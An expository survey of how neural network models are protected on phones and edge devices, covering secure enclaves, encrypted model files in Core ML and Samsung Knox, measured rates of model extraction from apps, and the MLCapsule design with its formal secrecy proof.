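# Protecting neural networks on phones and edge devices with secure enclaves

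## What is protected, from whom, and with what hardware

Phones, cars, cameras and wearable devices increasingly run neural networks on their own processors instead of sending data to a server. This keeps the user's data on the device, avoids network delays, and lets the software work offline. But the developer has to ship the model to hardware that the customer controls, where a curious user or malicious software can look for it and copy it. One response is to run the model, or its most valuable part, in a secure enclave, an area that the device's hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system.

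*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for protecting proprietary language models on phones, says that such a model may cost millions of dollars to develop. Anyone who copies it benefits from that investment without paying for it. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey, adds that someone with a copy of a model can more easily craft inputs that fool it, learn about the people in its training data, or get past a face-recognition check that depends on it.

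Most owners don't train a model from scratch. They download a public pretrained model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on private data. The fine-tuned model is the one worth stealing, and an attacker can also download the pretrained model it was built from.

### What a layer computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Most layers multiply their input, a list of numbers *x*, by a matrix *W* of learned numbers called weights, then apply a simple non-linear function *f* to each number in the result, so the output is *y* = *f*(*xW*). A common *f* is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. With *x* = (1, 2) and a matrix whose rows are (3, −1) and (1, −2), the product *xW* is (5, −5), and the output after ReLU is (5, 0). Anyone who has the weights and knows the network's architecture (the number, kinds and sizes of its layers) has the model.

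Multiplication accounts for nearly all of the work. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications to compute *xW*, but only 4,096 applications of *f*. Accelerators, which include graphics processors and the neural processing units (NPUs) in newer phones, compute these products many times faster than a main processor can. The owner would therefore most like to run the multiplication on an accelerator, but it uses the secret *W*, and accelerators are usually unprotected. Because the multiplication is linear (doubling *W* doubles *xW*, for example), an owner who has altered *W* in a known way can often correct the result afterwards. The function *f* generally doesn't allow this kind of correction.

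### What an enclave provides

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware feature that runs code in memory the device's ordinary operating system cannot read or change. The protected area is called the enclave. Everything else on the device, including the operating system, the apps and usually the accelerator, is called the normal world. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) names isolation and remote attestation as the two main properties of a TEE. Remote attestation gives an outside party signed evidence of what code the isolated computation ran. A third feature, sealing, encrypts data so that only the same enclave can later decrypt it, as *Trustformer* (2025) describes for Intel's enclaves.

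Isolated memory, attestation and sealing together let an owner deliver a model to a device the owner doesn't control. The device starts the enclave, and the hardware signs a report containing a fingerprint of the code inside. The owner's server checks the signature and whether the fingerprint matches the expected code. If both checks pass, the server sends the decryption key over a channel that ends inside the enclave, and the enclave decrypts the model in its own memory. It can then seal the model and leave the file in ordinary storage, so the next start doesn't need the server. The user can copy the sealed file, but another device can't decrypt it. Attestation proves which code is running, but that code may still have bugs.

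### SGX, TrustZone and protected virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let an ordinary application set up an enclave inside its own process. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps all other software out, including the operating system.

Arm's TrustZone, which most phones have, divides the whole processor into two states, called the normal world and the secure world. Android and its apps run in the normal world. A small separate operating system and a few trusted applications run in the secure world. Wang and colleagues describe the hardware that keeps the two apart. One controller blocks the normal world from up to eight contiguous regions of physical memory. Another blocks it from peripheral devices that the maker has assigned to the secure world.

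Protected virtual machines are newer, having arrived with Android 13 in August 2022. They rely on a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs beneath the operating system with higher privileges. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, records an owner for every page of physical memory and sets the processor's address tables so that no other party, including Android itself, can reach a page unless its owner shares it. According to Android's *Security* documentation, the privileged part of pKVM has roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for the Linux kernel, so there is far less code that could contain mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether this design is a TEE. Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android*, argue that it is not, because a single bug in the hypervisor exposes everything and the design lacks protection against physical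 attacks. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ASGARD*, accept both limits but still call it a virtualization-based TEE.

The amount of protected memory varies enormously. Older SGX machines mostly reserve 128 or 256 MB, and Intel says an enclave can use only about 93 to 96 MB of the 128. Since the third generation of its Xeon Scalable server processors, Intel has offered up to 512 GB per processor socket. But it dropped SGX from its Core consumer processors, so the large enclaves are in data centres and not on customers' own machines. Moon and colleagues report that TrustZone on phones typically has 10 to 32 MB. The amount is small because the maker fixes the division when the device boots, and nothing else can use the memory given to the secure world. Llama-3-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, takes 8 GB even at one byte per weight. Protected virtual machines avoid the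 fixed division by taking pages from ordinary memory as they need them. The hypervisor wipes the pages before Android gets them back.

For an app developer, permission can be a bigger obstacle than memory. Any application can create an SGX enclave, but a phone's maker controls its secure world. In Trusty, Google's open-source operating system for the secure world, a single party develops all the trusted applications and ships them in one signed image. Third-party apps are not allowed, according to Android's *Trusty TEE* documentation. According to *AnBridge* (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, 2026), makers are reluctant to open the secure world because the rest of the system trusts the code there, so a flaw in one trusted application can endanger software outside it.

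Protected virtual machines should make developers less dependent on the phone's maker, since code inside one has no power over the rest of the phone. Slides on the *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022) from the Linux Plumbers Conference list machine learning among the intended uses and call TrustZone "too privileged and fragmented". But Android's published rules allow only apps signed with the platform's own key to request permission to create a protected virtual machine, and the bootloader accepts only system images that Google or the device vendor has signed. Under these rules, an independent developer still needs the maker's cooperation, although Farina and colleagues present the framework as something app developers can use.

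None of the three gives an enclave an accelerator by default. Running a whole model in a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower, according to earlier work cited in *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). Phone makers leave the NPU in the normal world, where camera and photo apps use it, and pKVM likewise assigns all peripherals to Android. Wang and colleagues found that, on the main processor of their Arm test board, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it could begin its answer. The board's NPU speeds up that stage 12.5 times. Arm has designed a successor, the Confidential Compute Architecture, which can create enclaves on demand, but Kuhne and colleagues had to evaluate their 2026 design on a simulator and an older board because they lacked hardware that supports the new architecture.

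Many designs therefore split the model and leave the large multiplications to a processor outside the enclave. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), which attacks one such design, states that the device's owner can then observe the graphics processor and its memory.

### Who the attacker is

In their *SoK* on the security of AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by where they intervene. An input-level adversary controls what goes into the model and tries to make it err, for example with a doctored traffic sign. A model-level adversary gets hold of the stored model, and an execution-level adversary watches or disturbs the model while it runs. They attribute theft only to the model-level and execution-level adversaries.

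The easiest way to steal a model is to download the app, unpack it and search for model files, which anyone can do. Huang and colleagues consider model-level attacks often the more practical kind, because the attacker controls the installation that contains the file. Encrypting the file is the obvious countermeasure, but surveys of app stores have found many unencrypted models.

Encryption doesn't protect a model once the attacker controls the operating system, because the app has to decrypt the model to use it, which leaves the weights readable in memory. Enclaves are meant to prevent this execution-level attack, which Huang and colleagues consider practical when attackers run the app on their own devices. Attacking a phone while someone else is using it, or attacking the isolation hardware itself, requires stronger assumptions.

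Most enclave designs assume an attacker similar to the one in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), who controls the entire normal world and every connection between it and the enclave once the model has reached the device. The paper assumes that the attacker can neither listen in nor interfere before or during delivery, and that the device refuses to boot unauthorised code.

That last condition matters when the attacker owns the device. The owner of an Android phone with an unlocked bootloader can replace the software that contains pKVM and so remove the isolation. According to Android, unlocking wipes the user's data and invalidates any data a protected virtual machine had stored, and a remote server can detect the change from the device's attestation certificate. The model is safe from this attack only if the server checks that certificate before sending anything.

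Software is less able to stop an attacker with physical instruments, who might record the chip's power use, tap the wires between processor and memory, or read the memory chips just after a restart. TrustZone does not itself encrypt memory, so Wang and colleagues leave physical attacks on it out of their threat model and expect future hardware to deal with them. Moon and colleagues also exclude physical attacks. Kuhne and colleagues include them, and this is a large part of their case for the new Arm architecture. SGX encrypts memory, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes TEEs in general as a defence against software attackers, and points out that Intel gave up the original memory-integrity scheme when it moved to large server enclaves. Another program on the same chip can exploit some side channels without any instruments. Side channels are traces, such as timing or cache activity, that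 reveal something about a computation.

Huang and colleagues' list of stealing attacks leaves out the attacker who copies a model by querying it. Nayan and colleagues illustrate this attack with a contest between Alice, who wants the model inside a health app, and Bob, who defends it. Bob encrypts the model in the app, runs it in a TEE to stop Alice reading it from memory, and randomises the traffic between the secure and normal worlds in case she watches it. Alice then feeds the model inputs of her choice and trains her own model on the answers. Bob can make the answers less informative, but the enclave can't prevent this attack because the app has to answer its user.

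### What the attacker wants, and what counts as success

An attacker trying to steal a model wants either its weights or a surrogate, which is another model that does the same job. The surrogate's weights need not match the original's. Researchers judge a surrogate by its accuracy on the task or by how often its answers agree with those of the protected model.

Other attackers want facts about the training data. In membership inference, they try to establish whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training set. In model inversion, they try to reconstruct training examples. Defenders have concentrated on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), found that about half of the defence papers address intellectual property, compared with roughly a quarter of the attack papers.

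Access to the weights makes all of this easier. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Zhang and colleagues state the aim of most partition designs, which is to limit the attacker to black-box access where the model returns only a label. For example, a label-only image classifier returns "cat" without its 91% confidence score or its second-ranked label, "fox". White-box theft usually takes a negligible number of queries, while black-box theft often takes tens of thousands and produces a worse copy.

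They treat a model that runs entirely inside a TEE and returns only labels as the best result that any partition can reach. They trained surrogate models against this setup and against one with all the weights exposed. The surrogates were 4.24 times as accurate when the weights were exposed. For membership inference, a classifier used the surrogate's confidence about a record to guess whether the record had been in the training set. Exposing the weights made this attack only 1.36 times as accurate. On these figures, hiding the weights does much more to prevent copying than to protect the privacy of the training data.

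The label-only condition has some support in practice. Zhang and colleagues checked the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight common tasks and found that all 24 showed the user only a label. They did this before language models spread to phones. A language model returns a string of tokens for each query, which gives an attacker more to train on than a single label does.

### The assumptions behind the results

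Nearly all published designs assume that the enclave is secure and exclude side-channel attacks. Zhang and colleagues make these assumptions, as does *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), which studies language models whose owners disguise the weights before exposing them. These assumptions are reasonable for testing one idea at a time, but researchers have repeatedly broken real enclaves, and an attacker who owns the phone can also take it apart.

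The standard assumption is that the attacker also has the public pretrained model the owner started from. Zhang and colleagues further assume that the attacker can work out the protected model's architecture or find an equivalent one. Both assumptions seem realistic, given how many developers build on the same few public models. Access to the public model matters greatly for any design that exposes some of the weights, because the attacker can compare them with the originals.

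The usual limit on queries favours the defence. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker collect the model's answers for a set of examples less than 1% the size of the owner's training set, and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* keeps about the same limit. A company that serves a model from the cloud can charge for queries or cut off a suspicious customer. On a phone, the model runs offline and each query uses little battery, so a patient attacker with enough suitable inputs could go well past 1% unless the enclave counts queries and stops answering after a set number.

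Papers also differ on whether the attacker interferes. *Understanding the Security Boundary* assumes an "honest-but-curious" attacker, meaning that the device carries out every step correctly while its owner records whatever passes through the normal world. Wang and colleagues assume a more active attacker who may tamper with the jobs sent to the NPU to make the protected software leak weights. A design that has withstood only the first kind of attacker may fail against the second.

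## Encrypted model files in apps, and how they were extracted

The simplest way to protect a model inside an app is to encrypt its file, so that someone who unpacks the app cannot read the model. Apple and Samsung each offer developers a system that encrypts the model and delivers the key to the phone. Both systems must decrypt the model before it can run, and most successful extractions have exploited this.

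### Core ML on Apple devices

In 2020, with iOS 14, Apple added model encryption to Core ML, its framework for running machine-learning models inside apps. The developer creates a key in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and Apple's servers keep a copy. The developer then tells Xcode where the key file is, and Xcode encrypts the model as it builds the app (Apple, *Encrypting a Model in Your App*). *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) found that Xcode uses AES with a 128-bit key. AES is a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so the phone needs a copy of the developer's key.

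The encrypted model reaches the phone inside the app or as a separate download after the first launch. When the app first loads the model, the phone requests the key from Apple's server, sending the key's identifier, the model's name and the developer's team identifier. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the download and the decryption, and the phone stores the key for later. According to Packt's *Encrypting Core ML models*, part of a programming guide, the app loads the decrypted model into memory, and the file on disk stays encrypted.

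The developer's code hardly changes, because an app loads an encrypted model in the same way as any other, but the first load needs a network connection to fetch the key. The sample code for Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*, a 2020 conference session, treats a failure to fetch the key as a network failure. In *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer reported a different problem. Encrypted models had suddenly stopped loading in a released app, and Apple's server had responded that it had no record of the key, although the developer had not changed the code.

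In June 2026 Apple introduced another framework, Core AI, which runs neural networks on iOS 27 and Apple's other current systems. When an app first loads a Core AI model, the phone adapts the model to its own hardware and system version and caches the adapted copy (InfoQ, 2026). Apple's Core AI documentation covers file formats, caching, compilation and debugging, but it has no topic on encryption, which Apple still documents for Core ML. A developer who moves a private model to Core AI therefore seems to lose Apple's key delivery, and would have to encrypt the file and decrypt it in the app's own code. The cached copy would then need protection too.

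### Knox model protection on Samsung devices

Samsung keeps the key in the phone's secure world. The documentation of Samsung Knox, the company's security platform, describes a service for models in two formats of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. It works as follows:

1. The developer runs Samsung's encryption tool on the model, together with a policy listing the apps that may use it. Each entry gives an app's package name, its developer's signing key and the oldest acceptable version.
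2. The tool generates a random root key for this one file and derives two further keys from it. It encrypts the model with one of them, using AES with 256 bits. With the other it computes an authentication code over the policy and the rest of the file's metadata, so nobody can alter the list of permitted apps without invalidating the code.
3. The tool encrypts the root key with a public key that Samsung supplies, and stores the result in the file. Only the matching private key can recover it.
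4. Samsung's key server sends that private key to the phone once, after checking a valid attestation from the device. The key goes to a trusted applet, a small program in TrustZone's secure world.

When an app requests access to the model, a Samsung system service checks the app against the policy. The applet recovers the root key, derives the other two keys again, and accepts the request only if the authentication code matches. The applet can access its keys only while the phone runs trusted firmware.

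The tool encrypts root keys with a bundled public key, so every phone that opens those files must have the same private key. Anyone who extracted that key from one phone's secure world could open every file that depends on it. Each file records which key opens it, so Samsung can presumably introduce a new key after a leak, but files already in circulation would remain exposed.

### Where the model becomes readable

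Up to this point, Knox works much like delivering a model to an enclave, but an enclave would also run the model. Nayan and colleagues report that the phone decrypts a Knox model in memory when inference starts and then runs it as a regular plaintext model. They describe Core ML as similar. So in both systems the stored file is encrypted and the key is hard to get, but the weights are unencrypted in the normal world while the app uses them.

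A stronger cipher doesn't help, because an ordinary processor needs the actual numbers in *W* to compute *xW*. Cryptographers have methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, but Nayan and colleagues consider them still too slow for practical use. They report that a 2021 extraction tool recovered models despite three layers of encryption, because the app itself had to remove all three.

Attackers also benefit from the fact that most apps run their models on one of a few inference engines, the software libraries that carry out a network's calculations. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) point out in *Breaking SafetyCore* that most of these engines are open source and expect models in known formats. An attacker with privileged access to the phone therefore knows roughly what the decrypted model will look like and which part of the software will receive it. Downloading the model for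 each use without ever storing it has the same weakness.

Some developers make theft even easier by shipping the decryption key inside the app, which Nayan and colleagues list as a known failure of key management. Core ML and Knox avoid this mistake. Other developers disguise the model, for example by converting it to program code or removing all readable names from the file. This makes the model harder to understand but leaves the weights in the app.

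### How many apps encrypt their models

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) was the first empirical study of model protection on phones. It covered 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app markets, of which 1,468 used machine learning. Of the apps that used machine learning, 41% did nothing to protect their models. The figure is now more than five years old, but later studies give little reason to think the situation has improved.

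Nayan and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same detection tool on about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct, since many apps contain identical files. They could read 48.81% of the models in plaintext, and 33.83% of the distinct ones. The share of readable models rose over the four years they examined.

The two percentages differ because readable models are copied more often. On these rounded totals, each readable model appeared about eight times on average, and each of the others about four times. Some of the heavily copied files are probably public models or components that a supplier sells to many developers, so the count of readable files overstates the number of separate secrets at risk. But a supplier whose model appears in dozens of apps can lose it through any one of them.

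The models they couldn't read were not necessarily encrypted, because many apps store models in their own formats, which a scanner may not recognise. Nayan and colleagues found only 27 distinct encrypted models in the two formats their memory-extraction tool supported. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similarly low number. They collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and kept the 403 that used TensorFlow Lite, the most common format for models on phones. These apps contained 1,345 plaintext models and 21 encrypted ones (about 1.5% of the total). The search relied partly on the usual file names for such models, so it could have missed encrypted files with unusual names. Even so, encryption seems much rarer than the 59% of apps with some protection in the 2021 study would suggest.

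Performance is not a good reason to leave a model unencrypted. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model file in 0.02 seconds. In a separate test with a common image classifier, encryption used 3.28 joules, while two methods for protecting a model against theft by queries used roughly 30 joules each on a smaller network. They suspect that developers don't encrypt their models because the available tools work only with one vendor's products or one machine-learning framework. The research tools mostly support TensorFlow, but only about 7% of the models the team collected were pure TensorFlow models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues think a bigger reason is that most app developers know little about model theft or how to prevent it.

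### Google's and Apple's own models

Google and Apple leave some of their own models readable, and lack of expertise can't explain why. SafetyCore, an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024, checks images on the phone for nudity and other sensitive content. Google Messages uses it to blur such images and show a warning. Guyomard and colleagues examined SafetyCore on a Pixel 6 with Android 15 and found the classifier among the service's downloaded files as an unencrypted TensorFlow Lite model, so they didn't need to read it from memory.

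Google had compressed the model by quantizing it. Quantization replaces each weight *w* with a small whole number *q*, and stores a scale *s* and an offset *z* that a group of weights shares. The original weight is approximately *s*(*q* − *z*). If *s* is 0.02 and *z* is 10, a stored value of 60 stands for a weight of about 1.0. The phone needs *s* and *z* to use the model, so the file has to contain them, and quantization therefore does not hide the weights. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt a full-precision version this way and saw no significant difference between it and the original.

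With the rebuilt model, they could calculate which small pixel changes would alter an image's classification, which let them get sensitive images past the filter. The same method can also make the filter blur harmless images. Google may lose little commercially if someone copies this classifier. The greater risk is that a safety feature becomes easier to defeat once anyone can study it offline.

Apple, too, appears to ship many models without encryption. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from six system images for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TV, and from two devices, one of them virtual. Apple's own software uses these models to filter text messages, predict battery charging, rank suggestions and analyse photos. The researchers found learned parameters in plaintext in 368 of the files, and no encryption in any format that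 their analyser recognised. Apple distributes the system images publicly, so someone could copy most of the files without a phone.

Apple does not necessarily encrypt the other 769. The analyser's main test took a sample of up to 64 KiB from each block of stored weights and checked whether it looked like ordinary 32-bit numbers. Quantized networks and decision trees can fail this test even if someone who knows the format can read them. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a block holds weights when every sampled value is identical, as was true of 43 of the 281 blocks that passed. A stricter test that excludes them leaves 238. The total of 1,137 also counts some models more than once because they appear on different platforms. All 22 of the iPad models stored in Core ML's original format were identical to the iPhone versions.

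Apple ships most of these models in an undocumented compiled format, which gave them some protection. Agyemang and colleagues examined 855 compiled bundles and converted 155 into a form that Apple's public tools could load and run. They could then run the models on their own computers and test any input they chose. Inserting invisible characters between letters changed how the Indian English text-message filter classified 13 of 20 test messages.

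They also tested whether the system would detect a modified model. On a virtual iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed, they changed 16 bytes in one model's weights, which reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs. They observed no check on the weights when the model loaded. Apple verifies the system volume as a whole when the phone starts, so an attacker has to defeat that protection before making such a change. Knox's encryption mode would detect a modified model file because decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted data.

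Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports about a model that crashes the app loading it, and internal identifiers and a storage path left in the files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because the issues crossed no security boundary. None of the reports concerned the readable weights, so Apple's replies don't show whether it considers those a problem. Many of these models do small, specific jobs, and Apple may have decided they aren't worth encrypting.

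### How often researchers recovered encrypted models

Sun and colleagues extracted models from 66% of the apps that protected or encrypted them. Using methods they called unsophisticated, they ran the apps and looked for the decrypted models while they were in use. Most of the extracted models were commercial products, for tasks such as recognising faces and bank cards, checking that a camera is seeing a live person, and detecting malware. The researchers estimated that one leaked model could cost the parties involved millions of dollars.

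Three years later, Nayan and colleagues tried the same approach with much less success. They picked 10 of their 27 encrypted models at random and recovered none that was complete and useful. Some apps resisted the monitoring tool or never started their machine-learning function. Others required a phone number from a particular country, or a local bank account, before that function would start. The tool also had trouble locating where a model began and ended in memory.

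Ten models are too few to estimate an extraction rate, and most of these obstacles have little to do with encryption. For example, a researcher working through a list of apps will give up on one that requires a bank account, but a competitor who wants that bank's model can open an account.

More advanced attacks did no better on the models Nayan and colleagues had collected. They tested three:

| Attack | What it tries to obtain | Result in the original setting | Result on models from real apps |
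|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSniffer | The network's structure, from memory and bus activity | Reproduced | Failed because of incompatible log files |
| DeepSteal | The weights, by exploiting faults in memory hardware | Reproduced | Could not run; it supported only four outdated architectures |
| ML-Doctor | A surrogate model, from queries and answers | 92% to 94% accuracy | Could not load any of the eight models in its format |

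These results show that the published software was hard to use outside the laboratory. They don't show that the apps had a defence against the attacks, since none of the three attacks got far enough to test one. An attacker with more time might adapt the code. Nayan and colleagues gave two graduate students at most a week per project to judge whether published research could be reproduced at all.

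Huang, Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that extraction can fail more because of the tool's limits than because of the model's protection. They needed access to encrypted models to add watermarks to them, and began with the method from the 2021 study. It recovered only seven of the 21 encrypted models in their sample. They traced failures seen in a pilot study to two causes. Sometimes the method recovered a model without the information needed to use it, such as what its inputs and outputs meant or how the app prepared an image. In other cases the developer had written an unfamiliar decryption routine, so the method searched in the wrong place and found nothing.

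The researchers then extended the method to collect the missing information while the app was running, and recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models. They describe two of the encrypted models in detail, one for recognising skin cancer and one for warning blind people of obstacles, and each took about a minute to extract. They attribute the remaining failures to unfamiliar decryption routines. A custom routine can therefore defeat an automated tool, but it would probably only delay someone who studied the app itself.

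The watermark is meant for use after a theft. An app store would alter the model slightly so that it gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a secret pattern appears in the input. If another app's model responds to the pattern in the same way, the owner has evidence of copying. Huang, Zhang and colleagues watermarked the models in 327 of the 403 apps. In laboratory tests, their preferred method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when they had plenty of suitable data, but by up to 12.8 points when they had to generate the data themselves. Watermarking doesn't keep the model secret, and it is useful only if the owner finds the copy and can query it.

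They acknowledge that only system-level protection, such as a TEE, could solve the extraction problem. They say such protection has seen limited use on phones because it is difficult to support models from outside developers, which is consistent with the restrictions that phone makers place on the secure world.

### Using a model without extracting it

An attacker may be able to use an encrypted model without extracting its weights. Pastuszak failed to get the key to another developer's encrypted Core ML model because Apple had heavily obfuscated the code that requests and stores it. He then connected a debugger to the running app and called its prediction function with his own inputs, a method that worked but that he called "ugly". It requires the app to be running, and debugging someone else's app on an iPhone normally requires a phone with Apple's restrictions removed or a re-signed copy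 of the app. The model also remains tied to the app, whereas a plaintext copy could go into a competing product.

In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) automated the same idea for Android. Their tool finds the parts of an app that prepare and run its model, then makes the app execute them on inputs the attacker chooses. The app performs any decryption or licence check as it would for a legitimate user. They tried the tool on 1,511 of the most-installed Google Play apps with on-device machine learning, as of September 2021, and got meaningful results from 1,250 (82.73%). Among these apps, 821 stored their models in custom formats, and the tool could still use 88.43% of them because an app already contains the code to interpret its model's format.

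The 82.73% figure applies only to apps that ordinary tools can unpack and that run their models through compiled libraries, because Ren and colleagues excluded heavily hardened apps and those written entirely in Java. Unlike the extraction rates above, it measures how often an attacker gains working access to the model. That access is enough to offer the model's service to others or to search for inputs that fool it, but to get an independent copy, the attacker would still have to train a surrogate model on its outputs.

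That surrogate might be better than one trained on what the app shows its user, because an app may display only a label while the underlying function also returns scores or other details. Ren and colleagues judged that 90.3% of their successful cases returned enough information to help with further attacks, including the recovery of training data. Zhang and colleagues based their label-only assumption on what 24 apps showed on screen, so it may favour the defender too much unless the protected code discards the extra information.

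Knox partly defends against this kind of reuse. Its policy identifies an app by its developer's signing key, so it should reject a modified copy signed by someone else. Altered firmware also loses access to the decryption keys. An attacker who takes control of the genuine app on a phone that started normally might still pass both checks. Running the model inside an enclave would hide the weights from this attacker but wouldn't stop them from querying the model.

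## MLCapsule: sealing the whole model inside an enclave

Encrypting a model file protects the model only until the app decrypts it into ordinary memory. In *MLCapsule*, Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) proposed decrypting and running the whole model inside an enclave on the customer's own computer. They compared this with machine learning as a service, in which the provider keeps the model on a server and charges for each query. Keeping the model on a server protects the weights, but customers have to send their data to the provider. With MLCapsule, the data stays with the customer, and the provider is supposed to keep as much control over the model as it would have on a server.

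The design keeps only the weights and biases secret (biases are learned constants that a layer adds after multiplying its inputs by the weights). Hanzlik and colleagues assume everyone knows the architecture. A provider who also wanted to hide the architecture would need another tool to conceal the enclave's code.

### Setup

The customer downloads the enclave code, which will hold the model, and a service app, which starts the enclave and passes data in and out. The provider writes the enclave code, but the provider, the customer or a third party can write the service app. Customers can read the enclave code before running it and check that it never sends their inputs to the provider.

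After the service app starts the enclave, the code inside generates a public-private key pair, and the hardware includes the public key in its signed attestation report. The provider checks the report, encrypts the weights with the public key and sends them to the enclave. If the report did not include the public key, a customer could substitute their own key and read the weights.

The enclave decrypts the weights and seals them for the service app to store. The model can then run offline. In the published version of the paper, Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues add that the provider can check the customer's account during setup, so that only customers who have paid receive the weights.

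### Inference

To classify an image, the service app gives the enclave the image and the sealed weights of the first layer. The enclave copies the weights into its protected memory, decrypts them, computes the layer and frees the memory. It then does the same for each later layer and returns the final answer to the app. Working layer by layer matters because the enclaves that Hanzlik and colleagues used had only about 90 MB of memory for the application.

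Intermediate layer results have to stay inside the enclave. If the app could choose a layer's input and read the product *xW*, an input of 1 followed by zeros would return the first row of *W*. The prototype gives its layers entry points for software outside the enclave, but the security proof treats a classification as one call that returns only the final answer. A commercial version would need to prevent anyone from calling the layers separately.

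### The definition of model secrecy and the proof

Hanzlik and colleagues define model secrecy through a game. An adversary who knows the architecture sends a setup request, receives an encrypted model, and then submits inputs and sees the answers. A hidden bit determines whether the adversary is interacting with the real system or a simulation. In the real system, the encrypted model contains the weights and the enclave computes the answers. In the simulation, a program without access to the weights produces the encrypted model, and the answers come from an ordinary query interface, like a server's. The adversary then guesses whether the system was real or simulated.

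The design has model secrecy if some simulator makes this difference negligible for every efficient adversary:

|Pr[guesses "real" when it is real] − Pr[guesses "real" when it is simulated]|

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length as the keys get longer. An adversary who can't tell the two apart learns nothing from the real system beyond what the query interface would reveal.

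The theorem states that MLCapsule has model secrecy under two conditions:

- **Nobody can forge an attestation.** An adversary may load any programs into enclaves and collect signed reports on them, but still can't produce a valid report of a run that never happened.
- **The encryption is secure against chosen plaintexts.** An adversary picks two messages and receives the encryption of one of them, but can't tell which it is noticeably more often than half the time.

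The proof begins with the real system and turns it into the simulation in small steps, showing each time that the adversary would hardly notice:

1. Stop the game if the adversary sends a valid setup request without having run the enclave code. This would require a forged attestation, so it almost never happens. In every other case, the hardware generated the key that the provider uses, and the adversary doesn't have its private half.
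2. Answer the adversary's queries directly from the model instead of through the enclave. The answers are the same, so nothing changes.
3. Replace the encrypted weights with an encryption of zero. An adversary who noticed would have broken the encryption.

After these steps, the adversary holds an encryption of zero and can use a query interface, as in the simulation. The adversary's total advantage across the steps is at most the probability of forging an attestation plus the advantage in breaking the encryption.

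This result depends on an idealised enclave whose internal state the user can neither see nor change. Hanzlik and colleagues point out that it gives no protection against side channels such as timing. The game also doesn't limit the number of queries, so the theorem doesn't show that the provider can enforce a limit.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much the model's answers reveal. If 500 answers from a server were enough to copy a model, 500 from MLCapsule would be enough too, without contradicting the theorem. Hanzlik and colleagues say they can't do better with a formal definition, because any limit on this leakage would have to come from empirical data.

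### What queries can reveal

Some attackers try to calculate the weights exactly from the answers. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, did this for small trained networks that returned only labels. Their attack relies on ReLU neurons switching on or off as the input changes, which bends the border between two labels. The attacker can use many such bends to work out where a neuron switches, which gives its weights up to a scale factor and a sign. The attacker then calculates the sign and moves on to the next layer.

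Ito and colleagues attacked networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switched on, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs made of random numbers. This figure doesn't directly measure agreement on real pictures.

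The four-layer networks have only about 13,500 weights and biases, but attacking each one took about 5.3 billion queries. The six-layer networks took about 106 billion. At the price Hanzlik and colleagues quote for Google's image service, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, attacking a four-layer network would cost about $8 million. An enclave with no query limit that answered one query per millisecond would answer the same number in two months, at no charge.

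Such attacks are still far from working on most commercial models. Ito and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network is fully connected and calculates with high precision. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), attacks of this kind typically need 64-bit arithmetic and don't apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which use 16-bit numbers. Quantized phone models usually use even lower precision.

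Fine-tuning can make exact recovery easier, because the attacker may already have most of the network. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, cites work that recovered a language model's fine-tuned classification layers when the attacker knew the public pretrained part beneath them. It also describes attacks that inferred a language model's internal dimension from its output probabilities. Providers responded by restricting access to those probabilities, and an enclave's owner could do the same.

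An attacker who only needs a working copy can train a surrogate on the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how accurate such surrogates are when an enclave hides everything except the label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, a protected VGG-16 image classifier was 92.95% accurate and its surrogate was 14.62% accurate, where guessing would give 10%. Across their 12 main combinations of model and dataset, accuracy ranged from 11% to 49% for the surrogates and from 57% to 96% for the protected models. However, they limited the attacker to fewer than 500 labels for CIFAR-10, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who can collect 50,000.

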